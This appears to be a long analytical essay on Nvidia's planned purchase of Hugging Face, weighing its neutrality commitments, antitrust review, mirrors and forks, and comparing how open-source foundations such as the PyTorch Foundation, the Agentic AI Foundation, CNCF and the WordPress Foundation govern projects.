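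An owner can also give the asset away. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation, so users no longer need a promise from Meta about the PyTorch name. A company can transfer a single library or trademark this way and keep the rest of its business.

Another option is to give an outside body a veto over certain decisions. For example, a foundation can block a sale of the German search engine Ecosia because it holds a special share in the company. Hugging Face's founders could have tried to set up a similar veto before they met any buyer, though their investors would probably have objected.

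A public statement protects users much less than any of these. If a company makes a false statement in a securities filing, investors who lost money may be able to sue, but they would struggle to win if the company meant the statement when it made it. Securities law gives users of the hub no claim.

### What Nvidia is buying

NVIDIA announced a price of $12,930,300,000. The figure is apparently a joke, since 129303 is the code number of the hugging-face emoji. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion in cash, and employees would receive up to $1 billion in shares as an incentive to stay.

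Nvidia would get the hub, the staff, the brand, and the libraries that Hugging Face maintains, but not the three million models, which remain under their developers' licences. It would get little revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face was nearing profitability, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) estimates its sales at roughly $150 million a year. The price is about 86 times that, so Nvidia is presumably paying for Hugging Face's position among 18 million users and 200,000 companies.

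Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). They will receive some of the money from the sale, so they have reason to welcome it as well as fear it.

Hugging Face had reportedly been more cautious about Nvidia a year earlier. *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. The investment would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion and made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder, but the founders wanted to stay independent. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, didn't confirm the offer and told reporters that coverage of the company's fundraising could be "quite far from reality".

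At that valuation, $500 million would have bought about 7% of the company. If the report is right, the founders thought 7% was too much to sell in 2025, then agreed to sell the whole company in 2026. Delangue explained that "the planets aligned" over the summer and that the founders had grown more confident in Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Delangue had approached him. Users had been relying on the founders' wish to remain independent and had no say when the founders changed their minds.

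### What the commitments cover

Nvidia made its commitments in a blog post by Huang and in an 8-K, a form that American companies file to report important events to investors. secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026) lists the 8-K under "Other Events", a heading for news a company chooses to report. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) counts four commitments, three of them in the filing.

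| Commitment | Where Nvidia or Huang made it | What Nvidia could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face remains an open platform for the whole AI ecosystem | 8-K and blog post | Raise prices or add conditions for using an account |
| People can upload and download the models and datasets they choose | 8-K; the blog post promises support for models "from every model builder" | Show its own models first |
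| Other chipmakers stay supported | 8-K; the blog post promises "multi-accelerator" support | Support their chips later or less well |
| Nobody has to use Nvidia's hardware to build on or deploy through the site | Blog post and Huang's account on X | Make Nvidia's hardware the default |

Inside the Suits attributes the last commitment to Huang alone, but the company's blog post also includes it, so it is more than a personal remark. However, the commitment isn't in the filing.

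Nvidia would have to keep Huang's promises about Hugging Face, but he held no post at the company for nearly three weeks after its board accepted his resignation on 11 November. Neither the filing nor the press release about the resignation mentioned Hugging Face. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) noted that Huang had personally promised to keep the site open and asked whether Nvidia's strategy would continue without him. The board reinstated him on 23 November and he returned on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

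The announcement doesn't cover search results, rankings, default settings or the routing of requests. Suppose a developer searches the hub for a speech-recognition model and Nvidia's appears first, ahead of a better one that used to be at the top. Most people probably won't scroll far enough to find the better model, but Nvidia has still kept all four commitments, because the developer can download that model and run it on an AMD chip.

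Defaults work in much the same way. A model's page might offer a button that starts the model on a rented Nvidia processor, while the instructions for other chips are two clicks away. Hugging Face also passes users' requests to outside companies that run the models. If it chose the company automatically, a small change to the selection rule could move a lot of business to companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

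The commitments also do not cover usage data. A Forrester analyst told Axios (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*) that Nvidia would learn which models, datasets and designs were gaining popularity weeks before the press did. Nvidia could then prepare its chips for the next popular design before AMD knew about it, putting AMD behind without any user losing access.

The announcement gives no end date for the commitments, no procedure for complaints and no penalty for breaking them. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face would remain "independent", but Nvidia would own all of it and could normally replace its directors. Independence would require a more specific commitment, such as a rule that only Hugging Face's own managers may change the hub's policies.

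### Competition review

On 28 October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt its rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

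This is mostly a vertical merger, one between companies at different stages of the same supply chain. Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face distributes what runs on them, so adding up their market shares reveals little. A competition authority would instead ask whether Nvidia could harm rivals through the hub and whether it would gain by doing so. Nvidia could harm them only if they need the hub, and it would gain only if the extra chip sales were worth more than the users it drove away.

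The department was already investigating Nvidia's sales practices and its investments in other firms, and Nvidia also faces an antitrust probe in France. In a $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its leading executives instead of buying the company. US officials were reportedly also examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

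The department has declined to comment on Hugging Face, but it told Reuters that progress in "Super Intelligence", as the White House calls AI, would remain a priority. That statement is only weak evidence that the department won't obstruct a large AI deal.

In December 2021, the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, which designs the processor technology that many of Nvidia's competitors license. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* warns against comparing the two deals too closely. Rivals needed Arm's designs to make their products, whereas AMD can make a chip without Hugging Face but needs people using the hub to find models that run well on that chip.

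noze expects an authority reviewing a vertical merger to ask for interoperability and equal access rather than block the merger. Conditions for this deal could require Hugging Face to rank every company's models by the same rule and keep usage data from Nvidia's sales staff. They could also let rivals take complaints to an independent monitor. Such conditions would make promises from a blog post binding, at least for a few years.

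Rivals and users have the most influence before the deal closes, because Nvidia still needs approval. On 4 December the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. noze expects Nvidia to need clearance in several jurisdictions, but no other authority appears to have announced a review of this purchase.

### The default address and its mirrors

The hub's position depends partly on a default web address. A programmer who wants a model usually writes a command such as `from_pretrained("org/model")`, which names the developer and the model but not a website. A Hugging Face library fills in the website, and noze found that its code uses `https://huggingface.co` by default. Millions of programs therefore contact that site without their programmers having chosen it.

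Users can change this with the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting. A company might point it at a mirror, a server that holds copies of the models and answers requests as the hub does. Developers in China, where Hugging Face has been hard to reach since 2023, already use the setting with a public mirror. This works, but a mirror that fetches files from the hub on request would stop receiving new models if Hugging Face cut it off.

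Keeping a private copy is safer and quite cheap. Ten models the size of Amazon's Ergo would take up about 22 terabytes and cost some $500 a month to store, at $23 per terabyte. noze recommends keeping local copies of the models that matter, naming the exact version each program uses, and comparing checksums, short codes that show whether a file has changed. Copying all three million models would be much more work.

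A mirror that holds only a model's weights can leave out the advice that users of rival chips need most. The page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, had instructions for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release. Those instructions are in a separate text file, along with the recommended settings and links to further guides. The mirror would also lack other people's compressed versions, which are in separate repositories with their own pages.

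### llama.cpp's change of owner

llama.cpp is a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov wrote the first version in March 2023, by his own account in an evening, to run Meta's Llama model on a MacBook. Meta's own code required Nvidia hardware. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits Gerganov with opening such models to a much wider range of machines.

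On 20 February 2026 Gerganov's small company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which promised the team autonomy over the project's technical direction. The two teams planned to make new models in Transformers work in llama.cpp almost automatically and to make the program easier to install. Willison was optimistic because Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

Less than seven months later, Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia. Nvidia may soon be paying the lead developers of a program that became popular partly because it freed people from needing Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face made the promise of autonomy, but once the deal closes, Nvidia will control the budget and can replace the managers who are supposed to keep that promise.

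Gerganov responded to the sale in a post on X, writing that llama.cpp would stay independent of any particular hardware and that the community would keep developing support for every type of chip. He added that Nvidia's engineers had contributed to the project for more than a year. He is well placed to keep his promise of independence while he leads the project, but nobody has made a similar commitment about who would lead it if he left.

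However, llama.cpp has better protection than a promise. Its MIT licence lets anyone fork it, and it has many experienced contributors outside Hugging Face. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all sell chips that benefit from it, so they would have a business reason to pay for a fork. Roughly the same conditions helped Valkey succeed, and llama.cpp may be the easiest part of Nvidia's purchase to fork.

### Can everyone fork Hugging Face?

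When reporters asked Delangue about neutrality, he replied, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who wrote SiliconANGLE's article on open models, calls the threat of a fork "the real governance mechanism" and considers it stronger than any promise.

Delangue is right about the libraries. Anyone may copy Transformers or the download library, replace the default address and publish the result under another name. But users would have to install the new version, since Hugging Face would still own the existing package names. The fork would also need another site to download from, and Hugging Face hasn't published the software that runs the hub.

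A new hub could legally copy most of the weights if it followed each model's licence, but that wouldn't bring over the users. Developers would wait for the hub to attract users before publishing there, while users would wait for developers to publish. A group of large companies might overcome this by moving their own models at the same time, but someone would have to pay for the storage and downloads.

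The listings consist of model pages, discussions and links from each derivative to its base model. Others could copy much of the text, but existing papers and programs would still point to the old addresses. Developers would have to maintain pages on both sites, and many who uploaded small models years ago wouldn't bother.

Rankings depend on what people have downloaded and liked. A new site would start with no record of this, so visitors would find it harder to pick a reliable model from thousands of similar ones. The site could import public download counts, but not the private data or the formula behind Hugging Face's recommendations.

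None of the seven software forks in Robertson's comparison kept its original name or main web address, which suggests how much this matters. Unhappy users could move to ModelScope, which already works and has models and visitors. But Alibaba owns it, so they would be exchanging one corporate owner for another.

A fork is therefore a real threat to Nvidia if the company damages the libraries, but a weak one if it changes the search results. Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice-president for enterprise AI, made a mistake similar to Delangue's when he said that weights are just numbers and that programs such as vLLM run them on every available chip. Even if models keep working on AMD's hardware, people could stop finding the versions made for it.

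### The case that neutrality pays

The best argument for trusting Nvidia is that it would lose money by misusing the hub. Kerravala points out that Nvidia, unlike OpenAI or Google, doesn't need any particular model to win. It sells more chips when thousands of companies train and run their own models. Delangue wants to grow the hub from 18 million users to 100 million, and dropping support for rival hardware would make that harder.

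Nvidia also has a reason to want more customers. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue, and several of them are designing their own chips. Cheap open models could bring in thousands of smaller customers. He argues that if competition lowered the price of models and cloud services, more AI spending would go to Nvidia.

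Nvidia gains from a popular Qwen model only if people run it on Nvidia hardware. It therefore has good reason to welcome models from every developer, but also to limit the choice of processors. Its neutrality towards models isn't guaranteed either, because it has published more than 500 of its own on the hub and describes itself as the largest contributor there.

The hub is also small compared with the chip business it could help. If a slight preference for Nvidia's chips brought in an extra $300 million a year in sales and half of that was profit, the added profit would equal Hugging Face's entire estimated revenue. Nvidia would lose only if the preference drove away enough developers to reduce chip sales. A slight preference might not do that, since most users would tolerate it rather than move.

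Eric Hartford, the creator of the open model Dolphin, expects this kind of gradual change. He told Forlini that Transformers is "the gatekeeper for model releases" and already leans towards Nvidia because most people use its chips. He argues that under Nvidia's ownership, the maintainers would have an incentive to favour the company even without any conspiracy. They might test new models on Nvidia's processors before AMD's, and each decision would look reasonable.

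GitHub, the code-hosting site, is the closest precedent. When Microsoft bought it in 2018, the European Commission approved the deal without conditions, partly because closing the site to rivals would have driven developers away. GitHub stayed open to competitors' projects, which supports the view that a corporate owner can stay neutral. But Microsoft had also promised that GitHub would operate independently, and in 2025, when GitHub's chief executive resigned, Microsoft moved the company into its AI division.

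### Signs that the promise is holding

Inside the Suits plans to check Nvidia's commitments when the deal closes and again a year later. Its main test is whether people can upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. noze and SiliconANGLE suggest more specific things to check, including mirrors, model pages and who sets the hub's policy. The table combines their ideas with measures for subjects the commitments don't cover.

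| What to watch | If Nvidia is keeping its promise | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | `HF_ENDPOINT` still works and existing programs can still reach the hub | Downloads require an Nvidia account or a closed program |
| Model pages | Developers can post instructions for any chip | Pages give Nvidia's instructions a privileged place |
| Libraries | Code for AMD and Intel chips gets reviewed about as quickly as Nvidia's | New models reach rival chips later than they did in 2026 |
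| Search | Nvidia's share of the top results roughly follows its share of downloads | Its share of top results rises before its downloads do |
| Routing | Users choose who runs a model, and Hugging Face publishes the default rule | The default changes without explanation and favours Nvidia's customers |
| Decisions | Hugging Face's managers set the hub's policy | Nvidia's executives start to approve changes |

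Someone needs to record how the hub works before the sale closes, because later measurements will mean little without a baseline. For example, a university group could save the top 20 results for 200 common searches every week. If Nvidia's models filled 5% of those places before the sale and 15% a year later, the group would have a reason to investigate. Nvidia might simply have released better models, so the group should check whether their popularity had grown as much on ModelScope.

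Researchers can measure most of this from outside, but they can't see whether Nvidia's chip designers are reading Hugging Face's private usage data. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could check that, and Nvidia's announcement doesn't offer anyone such access.

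## Foundations as neutral owners

Meta transferred PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in September 2022, so Meta's rivals no longer have to rely on its promise to run the project fairly. But a foundation can protect only what it receives, and some owners have transferred a project while keeping its trademark, its update server or the final say over its code.

### What changes hands

The trademark is usually the most important thing a project hands over, since the open licence already lets anyone copy the code. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* includes the PyTorch Foundation's charter, as amended in January 2026. Under the charter, all trademarks of PyTorch and the foundation's other projects go to the Linux Foundation or to LF Projects, a company it uses to hold such assets. As a result, even Meta now needs permission to sell a product as PyTorch. Domain names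 and code repositories are often transferred along with the trademarks.

Contributors usually keep their copyright. The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, let contributors keep theirs and have them license their work to everyone, normally under Apache 2.0. A few foundations have asked contributors to transfer their copyright. The Free Software Foundation long required this for major GNU programs so that it could enforce their licence in court, which also gave one non-profit the power to relicense them.

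A project that joins a foundation keeps its maintainers and its technical rules. When the PyTorch Foundation began to accept other projects in 2025, it said that these projects would transfer their assets to the Linux Foundation while their maintainers kept running them. Most of those maintainers stay on company payrolls, so an employer can still move them to other work.

A company can also keep technical control after giving away a project's name. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, report that the Linux Foundation took technical control of PyTorch's main repository but not of the other 76 in the project's GitHub account. Even in the main repository, only Meta employees could complete the last step of accepting a change, because Meta ran its own systems directly on the newest code. This was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the handover.

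### Company seats or individual members

Under the usual Linux Foundation arrangement, companies pay annual fees, and the largest fees buy seats on a governing board that manages money, marketing and the brand. When PyTorch moved to the Linux Foundation, its lead maintainer, Soumith Chintala, wrote that technical decisions would stay with individual maintainers (PyTorch, 2022). PyTorch's first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

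The Apache Software Foundation's members are individuals, not companies. Existing members elect new ones largely for their past work, and the members choose the nine directors every year. A company can sponsor the foundation, but sponsorship gives it no vote or board seat. An engineer who moves from IBM to Google remains a member, and IBM can't name a replacement. The foundation's *Board Charter* allows the directors to delegate work to project management committees, each of which runs a project and votes on its releases.

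The two organisations also have different legal purposes. Apache is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it must serve the public. The Linux Foundation is a "nonprofit mutual benefit corporation", which serves the shared interests of its members.

Apache's rule stops a company from buying a vote, but a company can still hire many of the voters. If most of a project's committee worked for Amazon, Amazon would have a lot of influence without holding a seat. The Linux Foundation's arrangement makes company interests easier to see. It also raises more money, because companies get something definite in return, but it leaves out anyone who can't pay, including most users.

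### What happened when Meta gave up PyTorch

The best evidence on whether a neutral owner attracts other companies comes from Yue and Nagle's study of PyTorch. Control over PyTorch's future changed in 2022, but access didn't, because the code kept the same open licence. This makes it possible to separate the effect of control from the effect of access.

Yue and Nagle expected chipmakers to react most, because a chipmaker has to write code that connects PyTorch to its own processors. If Meta later dropped support for those processors, the chipmaker would lose much of what it had spent. This risk, which economists call hold-up, discourages companies from investing in something another company controls. An app developer runs less risk because it depends only on PyTorch's public commands, which Meta was unlikely to change much.

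Yue and Nagle collected the commits that 4,138 people made between April 2020 and September 2023, and identified their employers much as Foster did in her study of forks. Of these people, 1,402 worked at Meta and 569 at other companies, including 265 at chipmakers. The remaining 2,167 were at universities or had no known employer. Yue and Nagle treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because a few companies had heard about the plan before Meta announced it.

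The table converts their regression results into the share of each group that made at least one commit in an average month.

| Employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All other companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chipmakers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Cloud providers and app developers | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
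| University or no known employer | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Participation by outside companies rose about 35% overall. Chipmakers' participation doubled (up about 103%), while participation by other outside companies fell slightly. The paper reports smaller increases, 25.7% overall and 47.1% for chipmakers, mainly because it divides each rise by the later level instead of the earlier one.

Participation might have risen for reasons unrelated to the foundation, so Yue and Nagle compared changes in participation between groups. After the transition, participation by all outside companies together rose 3.1 percentage points more than participation by people with no known company, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participation by chipmakers rose 9.4 points more than participation by people with no known company and 11.5 points more than participation by cloud providers and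 app developers, and both differences were significant.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the PyTorch handover, and the boom that followed could have given chipmakers a special reason to work on AI software. To check this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, a competing library that Google controlled throughout. Participation in TensorFlow fell by similar amounts among chipmakers and other companies. The gap between the two groups widened by 9.8 points more on PyTorch than on TensorFlow, so the AI boom is unlikely to explain the change on PyTorch.

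Meta's participation in PyTorch rose during the transition and then fell back to about its earlier level. The fall was statistically significant compared with the previous year alone. Several experienced Meta contributors made their last commits just before the announcement, and Meta laid off about 11,000 employees in November 2022, so the change of owner may not be the main cause. Because Meta's decline offset much of the outside growth, PyTorch gained very few active contributors overall.

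Yue and Nagle divided the code into 158 areas and found that outside companies tended to reduce their work in the same areas as Meta did. This suggests that outsiders weren't simply doing the work Meta had abandoned.

Companies also did not need a board seat to respond. Intel increased its work well before it joined the board in October 2023, while Microsoft and Amazon joined the first board and did not contribute more. Nvidia was the only chipmaker whose participation clearly fell. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia already had little to fear from Meta because so many PyTorch users ran it on Nvidia chips.

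The study's main weakness is that it covers only one handover, which affected everyone working on PyTorch at the same time. PyTorch 2.0, released in March 2023, could also have attracted the chipmakers, because it greatly reduced the number of basic operations that a new chip had to support. The TensorFlow comparison can't rule this out, because the change was specific to PyTorch. But chipmakers' participation had already jumped in mid-2022, before the PyTorch team announced version 2.0.

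The paper is a draft from April 2025. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis, according to the paper. The results make hold-up a plausible reason for chipmakers to avoid a project that one company controls, but they don't show that giving a project to a foundation increases the total work on it.

### The PyTorch Foundation's board

The PyTorch Foundation started with one project and had six by August 2026, according to cross. Besides PyTorch, vLLM and Safetensors, it hosts DeepSpeed and Ray, which help developers train models and spread work across many machines, and Helion, a language for writing fast code for AI chips.

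A Platinum member pays $350,000 a year, commits for two years and appoints one person to the governing board. Gold members pay $150,000 a year and get one seat for every three members. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000 a year, depending on how many people they employ, and get one seat for every ten members, with a limit of three seats. Gold and Silver members can only nominate candidates, and the existing board chooses among them. Non-profits join for free, but the board decides whether to give them a seat.

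For example, suppose the foundation had 12 Platinum, 6 Gold and 20 Silver members. The Platinum members would appoint 12 people to the board, the Gold and Silver classes would have two representatives each, and the chair of the technical council would bring the total to 17, each with one vote. If the Platinum members agreed, they couldn't be outvoted on anything. Amending the charter takes the Linux Foundation's approval and two-thirds of the board, which here is 12 votes, so the Platinum members could supply all the votes needed.

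The charter bars the board from managing the projects' technical work, including their code licences and the rules for becoming a maintainer. The one exception is that the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree. On the invented board that would take 14 votes, so any four members could block it. The companies can therefore act against a lead maintainer who favours one employer, but only if nearly all of them see the problem.

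Companies also have some technical influence. Each Platinum member appoints someone to the technical council, which coordinates the projects and helps decide which new ones to accept. On its membership page, the PyTorch Foundation offers companies the chance to "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code". This influence may mostly mean that member companies' engineers get to know the maintainers, but it's odd for a foundation to advertise it when its board has to stay out of technical management.

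Companies also supply the hardware for testing. The PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026) names Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as critical contributors to the systems that automatically test new code. If AMD stopped lending processors, the maintainers would find it harder to tell whether a change had broken PyTorch on AMD's chips.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face could slightly change the board. Nvidia has had a seat since 2022, and Hugging Face joined in August 2023. Under the charter, a member and any company it mostly owns count as one member, so if both still have seats when the sale closes, they should end up sharing one.

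### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation for software that lets AI models act as agents. For its first three projects, Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructing coding agents. By December 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation listed ten projects, including Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different companies work together.

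The Agentic AI Foundation charges fees similar to the PyTorch Foundation's, but it limits Platinum membership to eight companies, and all eight places are taken.

| | PyTorch Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum fee and seats | $350,000 a year; one board seat each, with no limit on members | $350,000 a year; one board seat each, with a limit of eight members |
| Gold fee and seats | $150,000; one seat for every three members | $200,000; members nominate candidates for a shared seat |
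| Silver fee and seats | $5,000 to $75,000; one seat for every ten members, up to three | $5,000 to $75,000; no board seat among the listed benefits |
| Non-profits | Free; the board may admit one representative | Free; no vote |
| Who appoints maintainers | Each project | Each project; MCP's two lead maintainers appoint its core maintainers |

The limit matters for companies that join late. Huawei bought its own seat on the PyTorch board in 2023, but it is a Gold member of the Agentic AI Foundation, so it has to share a seat there. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, named 18 new Gold members in February, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) announced four more in May. In July, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed only one representative for the Gold members, from Shopify. Under the PyTorch Foundation's rule,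 22 Gold members would have had seven seats.

Anthropic and OpenAI developed the MCP Apps extension together and launched it in January 2026. Nalley, an Amazon employee who chairs the foundation's board, credits the foundation's neutrality for the extension. The foundation may have helped, but the two companies had published a joint proposal in November 2025, before the foundation existed.

The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget and the admission of new projects. It doesn't control the projects' technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement to users, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). After the protocol joined the foundation, the same maintainers continued to run it under the same rules.

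Those rules leave a lot of power with Anthropic's employees. MCP has two lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. Both work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra announced in Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026) that Den Delimarsky would join him in the role. The core maintainers include people from OpenAI and Amazon, but they can't overrule the two leads. Only the leads may propose a change to these rules, although two-thirds of the core maintainers and LF Projects must then approve it.

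When Model Context Protocol introduced this system, one stated reason for giving membership to individuals instead of companies was to "prevent capture by any single organization". That stops Anthropic from claiming a seat as a company, but both people with the final say can still work there. The published rules also contain nothing like the PyTorch board's power to remove a lead maintainer.

So MCP fails the first test for capture, because there is no binding procedure for overruling Anthropic's employees on technical questions. It does better on the second, because the specification is open and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make many of the products that use it. If Anthropic's maintainers changed the protocol to favor Anthropic, those companies could agree on a fork and bring many of their users with them. A small company that had built its product around MCP would have to follow whichever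 version won.

### A founder that wanted its project back

NATS, a program that passes messages between other programs, nearly left the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). Synadia, a company founded by NATS's creator, Derek Collison, contributed the project to the foundation in 2018. In April 2025 the CNCF revealed that Synadia wanted to withdraw it. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the Integrity of Open Source* (2025), the company planned to move the server software to the Business Source License, which HashiCorp had chosen for Terraform.

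Synadia had leverage because it still owned the trademark. The CNCF requires a company to hand over the brand along with the project, but a separate trademark dispute delayed the transfer in 2018, according to heise online's *Is a split imminent?*. The CNCF paid Synadia $10,000 towards its legal costs in that dispute, but nobody completed the transfer. Synadia's lawyers later called the agreement "too vague to be legally enforceable".

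The CNCF seems not to have checked who owned the name. Its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, said in Runtime's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute* that the foundation had more than 200 projects and had never faced such a case. It had assumed that companies would eventually follow the rules they had signed.

Each side also argued that it had done more for the project. In The Stack's *We want it back*, Synadia claimed responsibility for 97% of the work on NATS and said the project had "failed to thrive" under the CNCF. The CNCF replied that more than 700 other organisations had contributed and that it had paid over $90,000 for two security audits. Both claims about contributions could be true if hundreds of organisations had each made a few small changes.

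On 23 April the Linux Foundation decided to ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's trademark. Two days later Collison promised that a version of the NATS server would remain under Apache 2.0. On 1 May CNCF (2025) announced a settlement in which Synadia would assign its two trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation. CNCF kept the domain name and the repositories, and NATS stayed under Apache 2.0.

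The foundation won partly because it already held the other assets, including the NATS website and repositories. Synadia could have forked the code and sold a closed version, but users would still have found the open version at the usual address. If Synadia had owned the website and repositories too, it could have relicensed NATS as easily as Redis relicensed its own program.

The settlement didn't oblige Synadia's engineers to keep working on NATS indefinitely. If the 97% figure was roughly right, the CNCF could have ended up owning a well-known name with almost nobody to maintain the software. A foundation can stop its main contributor from taking a project away, but it still has to find money and people if that contributor loses interest.

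### A foundation without the decisive rights

WordPress runs more than 40% of the world's websites. Its co-founder Matt Mullenweg set up the WordPress Foundation in 2010, and his company, Automattic, gave it the trademark. The foundation then granted Automattic an exclusive licence to use the name for commercial hosting. Mullenweg was also one of the foundation's three directors and personally owned WordPress.org, the site from which most copies of the software get their updates and plug-ins.

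In September 2024 Automattic demanded that WP Engine, a competing hosting company, pay 8% of its revenue for using the WordPress name. WP Engine could have provided some or all of this as staff time for the project, but it refused, and Mullenweg cut it off from WordPress.org. WP Engine's customers could no longer install or update plug-ins in the usual way, though their websites kept running. In October WordPress.org also took over the page of a popular plug-in that WP Engine owned and began distributing its own version there.

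WP Engine sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California ordered the defendants to restore its access and return the plug-in's page while the case continued. The owner of a small hosting company probably couldn't have afforded the lawsuit.

The WordPress Foundation did not prevent any of this. It held the trademark but had given Automattic the most valuable commercial rights to it, and it had never owned WordPress.org. WordPress's copyleft licence still let WP Engine use and modify the code, but it did not cover access to the WordPress.org server, which every WordPress site contacts by default.

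Hugging Face could give the Transformers name to a foundation and end up in much the same position. Outsiders would no longer need to worry about the name, but the library would still fetch models from `huggingface.co` unless someone changed that too. Anyone who wants to know whether a foundation protects a project should therefore check who owns the trademark and the server, and what licences the foundation has granted.

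### Does a club of companies replace the owner?

As soon as the Agentic AI Foundation launched, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a mailing list of the web standards body W3C that it looked like "a pay for access model", citing its $350,000 Platinum fee. Cornejo (2025) replied in the same discussion, in a message titled *Re*, that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge members and mostly spend the money on staff.

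Cornejo is right that foundations need staff, but that doesn't explain why a fee should buy a vote. Apache also accepts money from companies but gives them no votes in return. At both AI foundations, the companies with guaranteed seats are mostly large suppliers of models, chips or cloud services. Students, hospitals and small developers depend on the same software but have no representatives of their own.

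If a few large companies came to dominate the Linux Foundation, they could influence many layers of the ecosystem at once. The foundation holds the PyTorch and MCP names, forks such as Valkey and OpenTofu, and the OpenMDW licence. It also has final authority over the PyTorch Foundation's money and must approve changes to its charter. The Linux Foundation's Platinum members pay $500,000 a year, and many of the same companies belong to both foundations.

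Defenders of foundations reply that the members are rivals and will watch each other. Nvidia and AMD both have people on the PyTorch board, and Google designs its own AI chips. If Nvidia asked the board to spend most of its testing budget on Nvidia hardware, the others would have a reason to vote against it, while a single owner could make that decision without a vote. Chipmakers' increased work on PyTorch fits this argument, since they seem to have believed that Meta could no longer drop support for their chips on its own.

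Rivals check each other only when their interests conflict. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell hosted software and benefit from permissive licences that let them use other people's code without paying, so none of them has much reason to defend the interests of a company like Redis. They could also agree on technical requirements that a company with ten employees couldn't afford to meet, without intending to exclude it.

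A bias can also develop without a vote. Mark Collier, who became the PyTorch Foundation's executive director in February 2026, argued in *Stewardship, Not Ownership* (Collier, 2026) that if the documentation and the fastest code favour one type of hardware, users' choices narrow even when nobody intends it. Eric Hartford expects a similar drift in Transformers under Nvidia. At the PyTorch Foundation, AMD's representative can complain to the board, but the board isn't allowed to manage the code.

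A club is still a clear improvement for a company that competes with the former owner and can afford a seat. It does less for everyone else, although they benefit when a rival objects to something that would also harm them. The foundations could reduce the problem by reserving board seats for maintainers and users, or by letting Gold and Silver members elect their own representatives. The PyTorch Foundation already lets Gold members elect representatives to its technical council, so letting them do the same for the board would be a small change.

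### The layers that foundations hold

Foundations hold much of the software for training and serving open-weight models, most importantly PyTorch and vLLM. They also hold several agent protocols and one of the main file formats, Safetensors, which Hugging Face handed over. Buying Hugging Face therefore won't give Nvidia control of the Safetensors name.

Some widely used programs remain outside foundation ownership. SGLang belongs to the PyTorch Foundation's wider "ecosystem", which gives it publicity without transferring its assets or changing its governance. Hugging Face still maintains Transformers and employs the lead developers of llama.cpp. Both projects could move to a foundation without much technical difficulty because their code is already open.

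No foundation appears to own a major hub. A hub is much harder to give away than a library because someone has to keep paying for storage and downloads. A foundation might address this by owning only the web address and the rules for search results, and paying one or more companies to run the servers. It could then replace a company that broke the rules, and millions of users would not have to change their programs.

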